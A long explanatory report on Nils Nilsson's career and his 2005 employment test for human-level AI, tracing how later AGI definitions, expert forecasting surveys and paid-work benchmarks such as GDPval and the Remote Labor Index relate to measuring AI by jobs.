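# Nils Nilsson's influence on definitions of AGI and on the economics of automation

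## Who Nilsson was and how obituaries and tributes remember him

Nils John Nilsson (1933–2019) was an American computer scientist and one of the founders of research on artificial intelligence (AI). He spent his career in California, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI, later SRI International) and Stanford University. He is best known for a robot called Shakey and for A*, a method for finding the shortest route between two places.

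He also wrote, over more than thirty years, about how AI would affect paid work. In 1984 he argued that AI would shrink paid human labor to a small part of the economy. In 2005 he proposed the employment test, which judges machines by the share of human jobs they can do. He meant it as a measure of progress toward human-level AI, his term for AI that can do what people can do. Later writers often equate human-level AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), and some define AGI by paid work. It is hard to tell how much Nilsson influenced those writers, because a definition can resemble his test without coming from it, and the tributes that followed his death contain very little evidence on the question.

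### Career

Nilsson spent his early childhood in Saginaw, Michigan, and moved with his family to Southern California at eleven. He earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1958, with a dissertation on detecting and jamming radar, then served three years in the Air Force before joining SRI in 1961. In *Nils Nilsson, 86, Dies; Scientist Helped Robots Find Their Way*, John Markoff of The New York Times described how the physicist Charles Rosen recruited Nilsson to work on learning machines, poking a finger at his chest and saying, "Radar? That's like doing research on light bulbs!" Nilsson began working on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 1965 he published *Learning Machines*, one of the first books about them.

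Nilsson next co-directed the Shakey project, from 1966 to 1972, according to Stanford News' *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86*. Rosen had pitched it to the Pentagon as a mobile sentry, though the researchers wanted a test bed for AI programs. The robot, named for how badly it shook, carried a video camera and a sonar range-finder and was linked by radio to a mainframe computer. It built a model of the room, planned its actions, carried them out and checked the result.

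Two pieces of Shakey's software outlived the robot. Nilsson, Peter Hart and Bertram Raphael devised A* so that it could cross a cluttered room. The program keeps a list of partly explored routes and scores the end point *n* of each one by adding two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of getting to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. At each step the program picks the route with the lowest total. If that route ends at the goal, the program stops; otherwise it extends the route. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, no route is shorter than the one it found. Hart told Markoff that he had come across his two colleagues discussing the problem in a hallway and went home to think about how to prove that kind of result.

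The other program, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), plans the robot's actions. Nilsson wrote it with Richard Fikes. It describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what the action makes true or false. To push a block to a doorway, for example, the robot must be beside the block; afterwards the block is at the doorway and no longer where it was. The program then looks for a chain of actions leading from the present state to the desired one. Many planning programs still represent actions this way, as Fikes noted in a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering.

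Nilsson was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, since renamed) in 1982–83. In 1985 he left SRI to chair Stanford's computer science department, which he moved into the School of Engineering that year and led until 1990. He retired in 1995. His textbooks introduced several generations of students to AI, especially *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1971) and *Principles of Artificial Intelligence* (1980).

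### His writing on work

The writings that bear on jobs and human-level AI are a small part of this output, and he spread them widely over time:

- 1983: In August, while AAAI president, he raised the subject at the field's main international conference, in Karlsruhe, and in a short paper that Trappl and Vasko (1983) printed in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, where he held that machines could do nearly all the world's work within about fifty years.
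- 1984: Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, made the case at length for the readers of AI Magazine, the AAAI's own publication, and asked why people dread a change that most of them ought to welcome.
- 2005: In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, again in AI Magazine, he proposed the employment test.
- 2009: In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, his history of the field, he defined intelligence as whatever lets an entity function appropriately and with foresight in its environment, a definition with no reference to jobs.
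- 2015: Nilsson, in *The Future of Work*, an essay for the magazine Pacific Standard, wrote that "this time really is different", since machines would take many of the new jobs as well as the old ones.

Nilsson helped spread the ideas himself. His 1984 essay also appeared in the journal Human Systems Management, where it reached readers outside AI. In slides for a Stanford course in spring 2008, he put the employment test directly under the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. He then listed occupations, including meeting planners, housekeeping cleaners and computer programmers.

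AI Magazine printed letters from five readers about the 1984 article in *AI's Impact on Employment* (Kornell, Park, Dungan and others, 1985), and most were unpersuaded. Robert Park of Ohio had told friends outside computing about Nilsson's forecast that machines would equal people within fifty years, and he reported that a typical reply was "They've been watching too much television." David Drager of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that after fifty years of automation, many more people had jobs than in the 1930s. Joop Schopman, writing from Utrecht, doubted that machines would ever match people completely but agreed that a huge unemployment problem was coming.

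Nilsson's reply sums up his concerns. He wrote that the problems were how to distribute income and how people could use their time well, not unemployment in itself. Drager had asked how often factory workers get to vote on automation. Nilsson answered that a ballot offering only "automate and lose your income" or "keep your dull job" was "a rigged election". He said workers should insist on a further option, in which the factory automates and the extra output pays them an income without the toil.

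So at least some of his colleagues knew this side of him by the mid-1980s. It evidently stayed with him. In the Pacific Standard essay, he wrote that over nearly fifty years of research he had become "increasingly convinced" that AI would have a major effect on employment.

### The tributes

Nilsson died on 23 April 2019 at his home in Medford, Oregon, aged 86. Ten obituaries and tributes, dating from the day he died to a memorial volume some years later, give a fair idea of how people remember him. None of them mentions his writing on jobs, income or human-level AI, including the 1984 article and the employment test.

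The tributes emphasize Nilsson's work on route-finding. Frank Chen, a venture capitalist who had studied under him, said in Axios' *Remembering an AI pioneer* that the work "motivated everything that's in Waze and Google Maps". Rebecca Beyer linked his algorithms to smartphone navigation, video games and the Mars Rover in Stanford Magazine's *Engineer and Robotics Pioneer* (2019). Packt Hub (2019), a technology news site, reproduced the AAAI's statement, which names Shakey, A*, STRIPS, a textbook and his presidency of the association. Synced, a Chinese technology outlet, listed five of his books in *AI Visionary Nils Nilsson Dies*. Both Synced and Packt Hub quoted his definition of intelligence from *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a book that several other tributes mention.

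Stanford News quoted John Mitchell, by then chair of the department, on Nilsson's unusual support for young faculty. Mitchell also recalled him urging junior colleagues to go out to dinner together and "send me the bill". A student reporter mentioned his lack of interest in start-ups in The Stanford Daily's *Obituary* (2019). Green Foothills, a conservation group whose board he led in 1973, published *Remembering Nils Nilsson*, the only tribute to quote from a life story he wrote shortly before he died. The quoted passages are about petition drives to protect open space south of San Francisco.

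Two of the ten come close to discussing human-level AI. One is *Remembering Nils Nilsson*, by Karen Myers, a former doctoral student. Myers (2020) recalled that even during the "AI winter", when funding and interest had dried up, he expected people to build machines that would "dazzle the world with their breadth and scope of capabilities". He told his graduate students to hurry with their dissertations because he thought major breakthroughs would come within five years. Myers wrote that he was off by a couple of decades. She did not mention what he thought such machines would do to employment, even though her tribute appeared in AI Magazine, which had published both the 1984 article and the employment test.

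The Axios obituary quotes a 1989 oral history in which Nilsson responds to a common argument against AI. Many computer scientists held that AI was hopeless because the amount of computation its problems require grows exponentially. Nilsson granted that this might be true, but added that "people do them." His reply is close to the idea of measuring machines against the work people do for a living, though Axios did not make that connection.

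The tributes omit Nilsson's proposal for measuring AI partly because of whom the writers asked. They quoted fellow roboticists, former students, department heads and family, but nobody they identified as an economist. A* is also far easier to explain to newspaper readers than the proposal, since they probably have a map application on their phones. The ten tributes also borrowed from one another, so one omission in April 2019 could easily have spread to several. A whole passage of the New York Times obituary recurs almost word for word in the Green Foothills tribute. Fikes followed the same obituary closely on Nilsson's early career and quoted Myers at length, and the Stanford Daily took quotations from both the Times and Stanford News.

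Even so, the university's writers had easy access to the Pacific Standard essay, which none of the three Stanford publications mentioned. Nilsson wrote it for a project of Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, less than four years before his death, counting from the end of 2015.

The only retrospective that discusses employment appeared during his lifetime. Lifeboat Foundation's blog article *AI Dangerous for Economics?* (2015), which draws on an interview with Nilsson at 82, begins with expert systems and Stanford robotics, then turns to employment and links to the 1984 article. Nilsson asked why anyone should see it as a threat if machines ended jobs that people dislike. The big problem, he said, was how to "distribute these goods and services to people who aren't earning a salary", and he raised income distribution and "reverse income taxes" as possible policies.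 He had given Drager much the same answer thirty years earlier. The article may differ from the obituaries simply because the interviewer asked Nilsson what worried him.

### Influence and resemblance

Obituaries are good evidence of a person's reputation at the time of death because they record what colleagues and journalists thought worth saying. The tributes to Nilsson in 2019 described him as a roboticist, a teacher and the co-inventor of A*. None of the ten mentioned the employment test, so it was probably not a famous part of his work.

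Obituaries are a poor source for finding out whether later authors used Nilsson's ideas, because the evidence is in citations and acknowledgments, which may be in documents that obituary writers wouldn't read. This report calls such evidence documented influence: a later text names or cites Nilsson for the idea it uses. One clear case that the obituaries don't mention dates from six years before his death. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI, discusses several ways of deciding when a machine counts as AGI. One is the "robot college student test" of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which a robot passes by enrolling at a university and earning a degree. *What is AGI?* then gives the employment test as a still more demanding standard and credits Nilsson for it by name.

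Resemblance is weaker evidence of influence. If a later text says something close to what Nilsson said but gives no sign of having taken it from him, even a strong likeness is not enough to count it as influence. The volume that Trappl and Vasko edited in 1983 shows why. In her paper for that meeting, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote that AI could in principle apply to every job in which personal contact is inessential, that new jobs might not make up for the lost ones, and that societies might have to loosen the tie between income and employment. Nilsson's paper in the same volume makes much the same case in stronger terms, and nothing in either paper suggests that one author got the idea from the other. Nor was it simply the common view at the meeting, since Makoto Nagao of Japan expected no serious labor problems from AI in the near future. Boden and Nilsson thought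 hard about the same technology in the same year and reached similar conclusions, and a writer in 2015 or 2025 could have done so too without having read Nilsson.

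## The employment test and the definitions of AGI that followed it

Nilsson proposed the employment test as a complete replacement for the Turing test in the 25th-anniversary issue of AI Magazine, in winter 2005. Complaints about the Turing test were common by then. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, published in the same issue, Cohen (2005) reported critics' view that the test relies too heavily on language and has too little to do with the physical world.

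### What the test requires

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organization concerned with emerging technologies, reprinted the central passage of the article on its website. Nilsson reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people can do, and that people's jobs are among those things. To pass his test, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Until then, the measure of progress is "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines":

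progress = (jobs that machines can do acceptably) ÷ (all jobs on the list)

Nilsson took the list from America's Job Bank, an online catalogue of job classifications, and printed a sample of 22. Some are desk jobs, such as financial examiner, paralegal and geographer. Others are manual, such as roofer's helper, dishwasher and small engine repairer, and several depend on dealing with people, such as tour guide, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson (2008) reused the sample in his Stanford slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, and put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs.

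A program that could do only the jobs of proofreader and computer programmer would score 2 out of 22, or about 9%. As worded, the score is a fraction of the kinds of job, so geographer counts as much as retail salesperson, although far more people work as retail salespeople.

Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs. In a later passage of the article, which MIRI quoted, he was content to test "whether or not we have the capability to automate them", partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. If a machine could do a hotel receptionist's job, that job counts toward the score even if the hotel keeps her because guests like her, so a high score is compatible with full employment.

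Nilsson also argued that engineers should build "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of human jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose systems. The general-purpose systems would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn.

That condition matters because the fraction alone can't distinguish a general system from a large collection of narrow ones. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. With enough such programs the fraction could climb, although none of them could learn a new job. Nilsson's central claim was that if we had human-level AI, machines could do most paid tasks. It doesn't follow that machines able to do most paid tasks have human-level intelligence, unless they are also educable. By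 2008 he seemed less committed to educating machines as a route to human-level AI. His slides list the education of child-like programs as the last of six approaches, and he answered the question of which would succeed with "We'll have to wait and see!"

Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that the test was "far too difficult" because nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointed out that humans do every one of them. This reply works if "human-level" means the level of humanity as a whole. No single person can do all 22 jobs, so a machine that could do them would be well above any individual. But most adults could learn a good number of them, given time, so comparing a machine with one person is fairer if the comparison is about what the machine can learn.

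The standard for passing the test varies within Nilsson's eight-page article. He wrote of "the jobs" that humans do, of "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", and of "economically important jobs". Some later writers took a strict standard from the article, and others took a lenient one.

### Writers who cite the test

The Foresight Institute called the proposal the "Nilsson Test" and compared it with the coffee test, which comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass the coffee test, a robot must go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight treated making coffee as a small part of one of Nilsson's 22 jobs, maid and housekeeping cleaner. Its *AI: how close are we?* doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing the coffee test, "much less the full Nilsson Test". The name doesn't seem to have caught on, and MIRI and Wikipedia both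 used Nilsson's own term.

Adams, Arel and ten colleagues made more substantial use of Nilsson in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They had set out to draw a roadmap to AGI, partly at a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They judged human intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure, so they settled for a "pragmatic goal" and quoted Nilsson's passage about paid tasks and educable systems to describe it.

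The roadmap's milestones track human development from birth to adulthood rather than the number of jobs machines can do. They draw on Jean Piaget's stages of childhood and Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from the people around them. One of the roadmap's seven scenarios requires a machine to learn video games that its developers did not know in advance.

A likely reason is that the employment test doesn't measure early progress. Adams and colleagues complained that Watson, the IBM system that beat two *Jeopardy* champions in 2011, lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. A machine with that much common sense would have been a major advance, but it would have scored zero out of 22 because a five-year-old's abilities aren't enough to hold a job. Adams and colleagues did keep something close to Nilsson's idea of an educable system. One of their requirements, adapted from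 the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray, is that a machine should take on new tasks without reprogramming.

In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Ben Goertzel, one of the twelve, presented Nilsson's article as typical of the "pragmatic approach" to general intelligence. Goertzel explained that Nilsson was interested only in whether a machine can do the useful things people do, not in whether it can pass for a person. On this view, he wrote, once AI makes humans obsolete in most practical activities, we should credit it with human-level general intelligence. Goertzel thus turned Nilsson's claim about what human-level AI would imply into a definition of it.

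In MIRI's article, Luke Muehlhauser took the test more literally. He ranked it as the hardest of four possible definitions of AGI, above Goertzel's robot college student test, the coffee test, and a version of the Turing test in which a program must fool half the judges during a 30-minute conversation.

To make the employment test practical, he suggested drawing up an official list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. A would-be truck driver, for example, would take both the written and driving exams for a US commercial license. He admitted this was a bit "unfair", because probably no human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he thought many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them with a lifetime of training. He also thought an AGI could train much faster, because it would have a near-perfect memory and wouldn't need sleep.

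Using exams makes the test easier to run, but also easier to pass, because a licensing exam covers only some of the tasks in a job. Examiners assume that a human who passes can do the rest, which may not be true of a machine. Muehlhauser adopted Nilsson's test only provisionally because he knew that milestones can disappoint. Leading researchers had once thought that a first-rate chess program would reveal the core of human intellect, but AGI still seemed decades away after chess programs surpassed the best human players. Muehlhauser wrote that Nilsson's test "will do for now" and that he expected to choose a new definition within 20 years.

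In spring 2024, Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* credited Nilsson with a much weaker test than his own, which a machine passes when it performs "an economically important job at least as well as humans". This version required only one job, whereas Nilsson had wanted them all. One job is under 5% of his sample and less than 0.1% of the full list.

By Wikipedia's summary, that bar is so low that a calculating machine of around 1950 would pass a test for AGI. Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a list of definitions with dates, quotes Alan Turing in 1947 on the ACE, an electronic computer he was designing. Turing expected it to do any job a human computer could do, in one ten-thousandth of the time. The job was economically important, and the machine would be better at it. Editors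 have since rewritten Wikipedia's list of tests, and by late November 2026 the entry on the employment test seems to have been removed.

These five citations clearly document Nilsson's influence, but they come largely from one small circle and should not be counted as five independent decisions that his test was the right one. The Foresight post that named the test discusses the AGI Roadmap. Goertzel worked on the roadmap, wrote the 2023 paper, and commented on Muehlhauser's draft. All four of Muehlhauser's tests were among the six on Wikipedia's list.

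### Definitions that resemble it

The idea of judging AI by human work is much older than 2005. According to Wikipedia, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do".

OpenAI later defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", but OpenAI did not credit the definition to him or anyone else, so the resemblance doesn't establish that he influenced it.

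The two standards can also give different results. A machine that does a roofer's helper's job only acceptably meets Nilsson's standard but not OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform people. OpenAI's wording also suggests weighting work by its value. In an economy with ten jobs, three of which produce 60% of the value, machines that outperform people at those three jobs and can do no others would meet OpenAI's threshold but score 30% on Nilsson's scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a looser description in 2025. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* quotes him describing AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", with no reference to paid work.

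Three people have proposed replacements for the Turing test that involve real work. None of them mentions Nilsson.

Brooks, a roboticist, chose two jobs in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*. One is elder care, done by a robot that lives in a person's home for ten or twenty years and at some point has to help its owner out of bed and decide whether to tell the family about an embarrassing accident. The other is designing a hospital's dialysis ward, done by an AI planner. Brooks stipulated that it must be the first dialysis ward ever, so that the planner can't simply learn from thousands of existing ones. He said he could equally well have picked other occupations, because most are just as subtle. The care robot's job is much like that of the home health aide on Nilsson's list. Nilsson knew of Brooks, whose insect-like robots appear in the 2008 slides, but that is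 no evidence that Brooks had read Nilsson on employment.

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing, while humans approved some steps and signed the documents. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, intended this as a test of "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI. The test is a poor measure of "human-level" ability, because most people would fail it and an AI might pass it by getting lucky with one product.

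The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the proposal closest to Nilsson's. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) described a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs several days of remote work. The machine might train as a call center operator, then take calls and receive feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human with the same computer, software and internet access. Ng wanted the judge to keep the job secret beforehand because developers tend to tune their systems, at least indirectly, to any published test. He added that it would be good if every system failed, since that would reduce the hype about AGI.

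| Standard | How much work | Physical work | What counts | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (2005) | All jobs, with progress as a fraction | Yes | Capability | Acceptable |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Most work, by economic value | Unspecified | Capability | Better |
| Wikipedia's summary (2024) | One job | Optional | Performance of the job | At least as good |
| Brooks | Two jobs, as examples | One of the two | Years of service | As good as one could expect |
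| Suleyman | One business | No | Real profit | No comparison |
| Ng | Any remote job, at the judge's choice | No | Performance in a trial | As good as a skilled worker |

Leaving out physical work makes a large difference. Perhaps eight of Nilsson's 22 jobs could be done remotely, including programmer, paralegal and proofreader. A machine could therefore pass every trial Ng's judges might devise but score only around 36% on Nilsson's sample, because it couldn't do physical work such as washing dishes.

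Ng's test and Wikipedia's summary both involve a single job, but Ng's test is much harder. Under the summary, a developer can choose the job and build a machine for it. Under Ng's rules, the machine has to be ready for any job the judge picks. If a machine can do half of all remote jobs and the judge picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of passing. Its chance of passing five such trials in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Enough random trials would give a practical estimate of Nilsson's fraction for remote work, without the need to test each of more than 1,500 jobs.

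People also disagree about what would show that a machine can do a job. Muehlhauser was willing to accept exams. Brooks deliberately gave no score, arguing that no multiple-choice test earns anyone a PhD, and said that people would have to keep challenging the machines for many years. His argument is better where mistakes take a long time to appear, as in elder care, but a test that takes years is of little use for judging this year's systems.

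### Objections to measuring AI by paid work

The sociologist Antonio Casilli criticizes Nilsson's employment test in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He objects that it rewards machines for replacing paid, recognized jobs and ignores the unpaid or unseen work on which AI depends. His examples are people who label images or moderate posts for very little money, and ordinary internet users who supply training data for free whenever they identify objects in a picture to prove that they aren't bots.

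Casilli extends the point to the hidden part of every job. A lawyer's court appearances are easy to see, but much of a lawyer's work is routine, such as putting evidence in a file. In his view, studies of automation count the visible tasks and so exaggerate how easily machines can replace a whole occupation.

Nilsson's test excludes unpaid work. It covers jobs "at which people are employed", so it counts a maid's cleaning but not cleaning your own kitchen. Still, Nilsson presented jobs as only some of what a human-level machine should be able to do. His sample of jobs also includes plenty of badly paid, easily overlooked work, such as dishwashing and hand packing.

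The objection about hidden chores is weaker against Nilsson's test, because the test requires a machine to do the whole job. A machine that could argue in court but not file the evidence could not do a lawyer's job. This makes the test stricter than the task-by-task studies that Casilli criticizes.

His strongest point concerns machines that only appear to do the work. Suppose a company sells an automated receptionist, but workers abroad secretly handle the difficult calls. By Nilsson's wording, the machine has not done the job, but an examiner who looked only at the results would pass it, so the examiner would also need to check whether people were answering any of the calls. Earlier work by data labelers would not disqualify a machine that could now do the job alone, because Nilsson wanted people to teach the machines much as they teach new employees.

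A more basic objection is that skill at work isn't the same as intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests reasoning in AI systems, rejects the definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, whose latest entry dates from 2025, quotes the foundation's reason: "Measuring task-specific skill is not a good proxy for intelligence." The foundation accepts that automating work is a useful goal, but it follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. If two systems do a paralegal's job equally well, but one needed a month of instruction and the other millions of examples, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

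This is a good argument against the fraction, which would be the same for both systems. It is weaker against the rest of Nilsson's proposal, because he also wanted machines that could learn new jobs rather than a collection of special-purpose programs. But his test does not measure how quickly a machine learns. Of the later tests, only Ng's comes close to measuring this, because it gives the machine just a few days to learn a job that its developers did not know about in advance.

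## Expert surveys and benchmarks that count jobs and tasks

Forecasters need to specify what a machine must be able to do to count as human-level AI, because a prediction that it will arrive by 2040 means little otherwise. Several of the best-known surveys of AI researchers have therefore asked when machines will be able to do people's jobs, or the tasks that make up those jobs. These questions are close to Nilsson's employment test, but there is little sign that the survey writers took the idea from him.

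### Surveys of AI researchers

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported asking four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. By this they meant a machine able to work in most professions and do no worse than a typical person. The median estimates were a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. This definition sets a lower bar than Nilsson's, since 12 of his 22 sample jobs would count as "most". The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) noted in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that people from AGI groups supplied over 40% of the 170 responses and gave the earliest dates.

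Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a survey at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked about tasks instead of jobs, because an AI system might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

The 21.5% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the question was about the present, yet the answers covered the entire possible range. Respondents had a definition of a paid task but no list to count from, which Nilsson's test at least provides.

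The median respondent saw an even chance that AI would be able to do 90% of paid tasks within 25 years. That figure allows many narrow systems to divide the tasks among them. For a single "broadly capable" system, the median was 32.5 years. The distinction between the two cases is much like Nilsson's between special-purpose programs and one educable machine. At 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years in both cases, perhaps because respondents thought anything able to do nearly all paid work would have to be general. The paper's reference list does not include Nilsson, so the resemblance is not documented influence.

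The 2020 journal version has "extreme labor displacement" in its title, which goes further than the survey questions did. Respondents estimated what machines could feasibly do, which doesn't tell us how many people would lose their jobs.

The largest series of surveys began in 2016. For the third, in the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They used two definitions:

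- High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The term is the same as Müller and Bostrom's, but the standard is much higher.
- Full automation of labor arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Grace and colleagues did not credit Nilsson or anyone else for either definition. Both definitions are stricter than the employment test, which requires only that a machine do a job acceptably, whatever the cost.

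| Year of survey | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation | about 2136 |
| 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | about 2043 |
| 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

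In 2023, the researchers' forecast for occupations was 69 years later than their forecast for tasks, and the gap was also over sixty years in both earlier surveys. This is surprising, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues found this surprising and did not know the cause, but they suggested some possibilities. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The largest group of answers named computing and mathematical jobs, similar to the respondents' own. Considering hard cases first may have led respondents to give later dates. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others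 may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the instructions told them to ignore adoption.

That last mistake is easy to make, even for specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes the estimate for full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. Busy respondents could have misread the question the same way.

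The answers also depend a lot on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 17 years when they asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task, but 34 years when they named the years and asked for the probabilities.

So the gap probably doesn't reflect a considered belief that jobs would take seven decades longer to automate than their tasks. It is still a problem for a test framed in jobs, because a question about jobs makes people think of employers and customers too, while Nilsson asked only whether machines could do the work. Anyone who applies his test by asking people's opinions should expect later dates than a question about tasks would give.

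Newer surveys suggest that the older dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters, who were last asked about timelines in April and May 2026. Earlier, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set soon after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

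In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work, but only one in twenty US workers thought so about their own jobs. The staff know the technology better, but their employer benefits if they are right, and much of their work is on computers.

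### Nilsson's own dates

Nilsson also made predictions with dates, and some can now be checked. In 1984 he reported that many AI scientists expected machines to equal people "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", or between 2004 and 2034. The early date was wrong, since in 2005 Nilsson was still proposing human-level AI as a distant goal.

The later date could still prove right, and it looks more likely now than it did ten years ago. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061, and in the 2023 survey that date moved up to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates from prediction markets, and from models based on trends in computing power, in the 2030s.

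In 1983 Nilsson thought machines could do nearly all the world's work by about 2033. His later estimate, which Bostrom printed in *Superintelligence* (2014), was more cautious. He put the chance of AI being able to do around 80% of jobs at least as well as people at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. This is close to the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Bostrom's use of the estimate shows that he knew Nilsson liked to measure AI by jobs, but not that the survey's wording came from Nilsson.

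Nilsson was vaguer about employment, allowing "a generation or two" for the full effect. Two thirty-year generations, counted from 1984, end in 2044. Economists expect a less drastic effect by then. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its academic partners surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, forecasters and members of the public. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives the economists' forecasts for labor-force participation, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in 2025. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecast for 2050 is 55%, and even their 10th-percentile forecast is 45.5%.

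That is far from paid work shrinking to a small part of the economy. But participation is a crude measure of what Nilsson had in mind, because it includes people who can't find work and ignores how many hours employed people work.

### Ten jobs of ten tasks

Counting jobs can give a very different result from counting tasks. Suppose an economy has ten jobs, each made of ten different tasks that take equal time. System A can do nine of the tasks in every job, while System B can do three whole jobs and nothing else.

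| | Score by task | Score by job |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 of 100 = 90% | 0 of 10 = 0% |
| System B | 30 of 100 = 30% | 3 of 10 = 30% |

B scores much higher than A on Nilsson's fraction, although A can automate three times as much work. A might also reduce employment more. An employer with ten people in the same job could have A do nine tenths of the work and keep one person to do the rest, and A would still score zero.

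A machine can do well on separate tasks and still be unreliable at a whole job, because small errors add up. If a job has ten steps and the machine gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, assuming the errors are independent.

### Benchmarks of paid work

AI developers compare systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and some of these now consist of work that people do for pay. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with 14 years of experience on average. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare unlabeled work from the machine and a human.

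In October 2025 the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human on 47.6% of a sample of 220 tasks. The score reflects taste as well as correctness, since human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Performance was rising steadily from one model to the next, so the figure is a baseline rather than a measure of current ability.

GDPval scores tasks, so it could give system A 90%. It also leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job. Each task comes with full instructions, whereas employees often have to work out what their boss wants. The tasks involve no manual labor or communication with other people. OpenAI chose only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. The paper's introduction draws on economists' studies of automation and does not mention Nilsson.

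*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whole jobs. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 real projects by freelancers in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. A system gets credit only if human judges think a reasonable client would accept the finished work.

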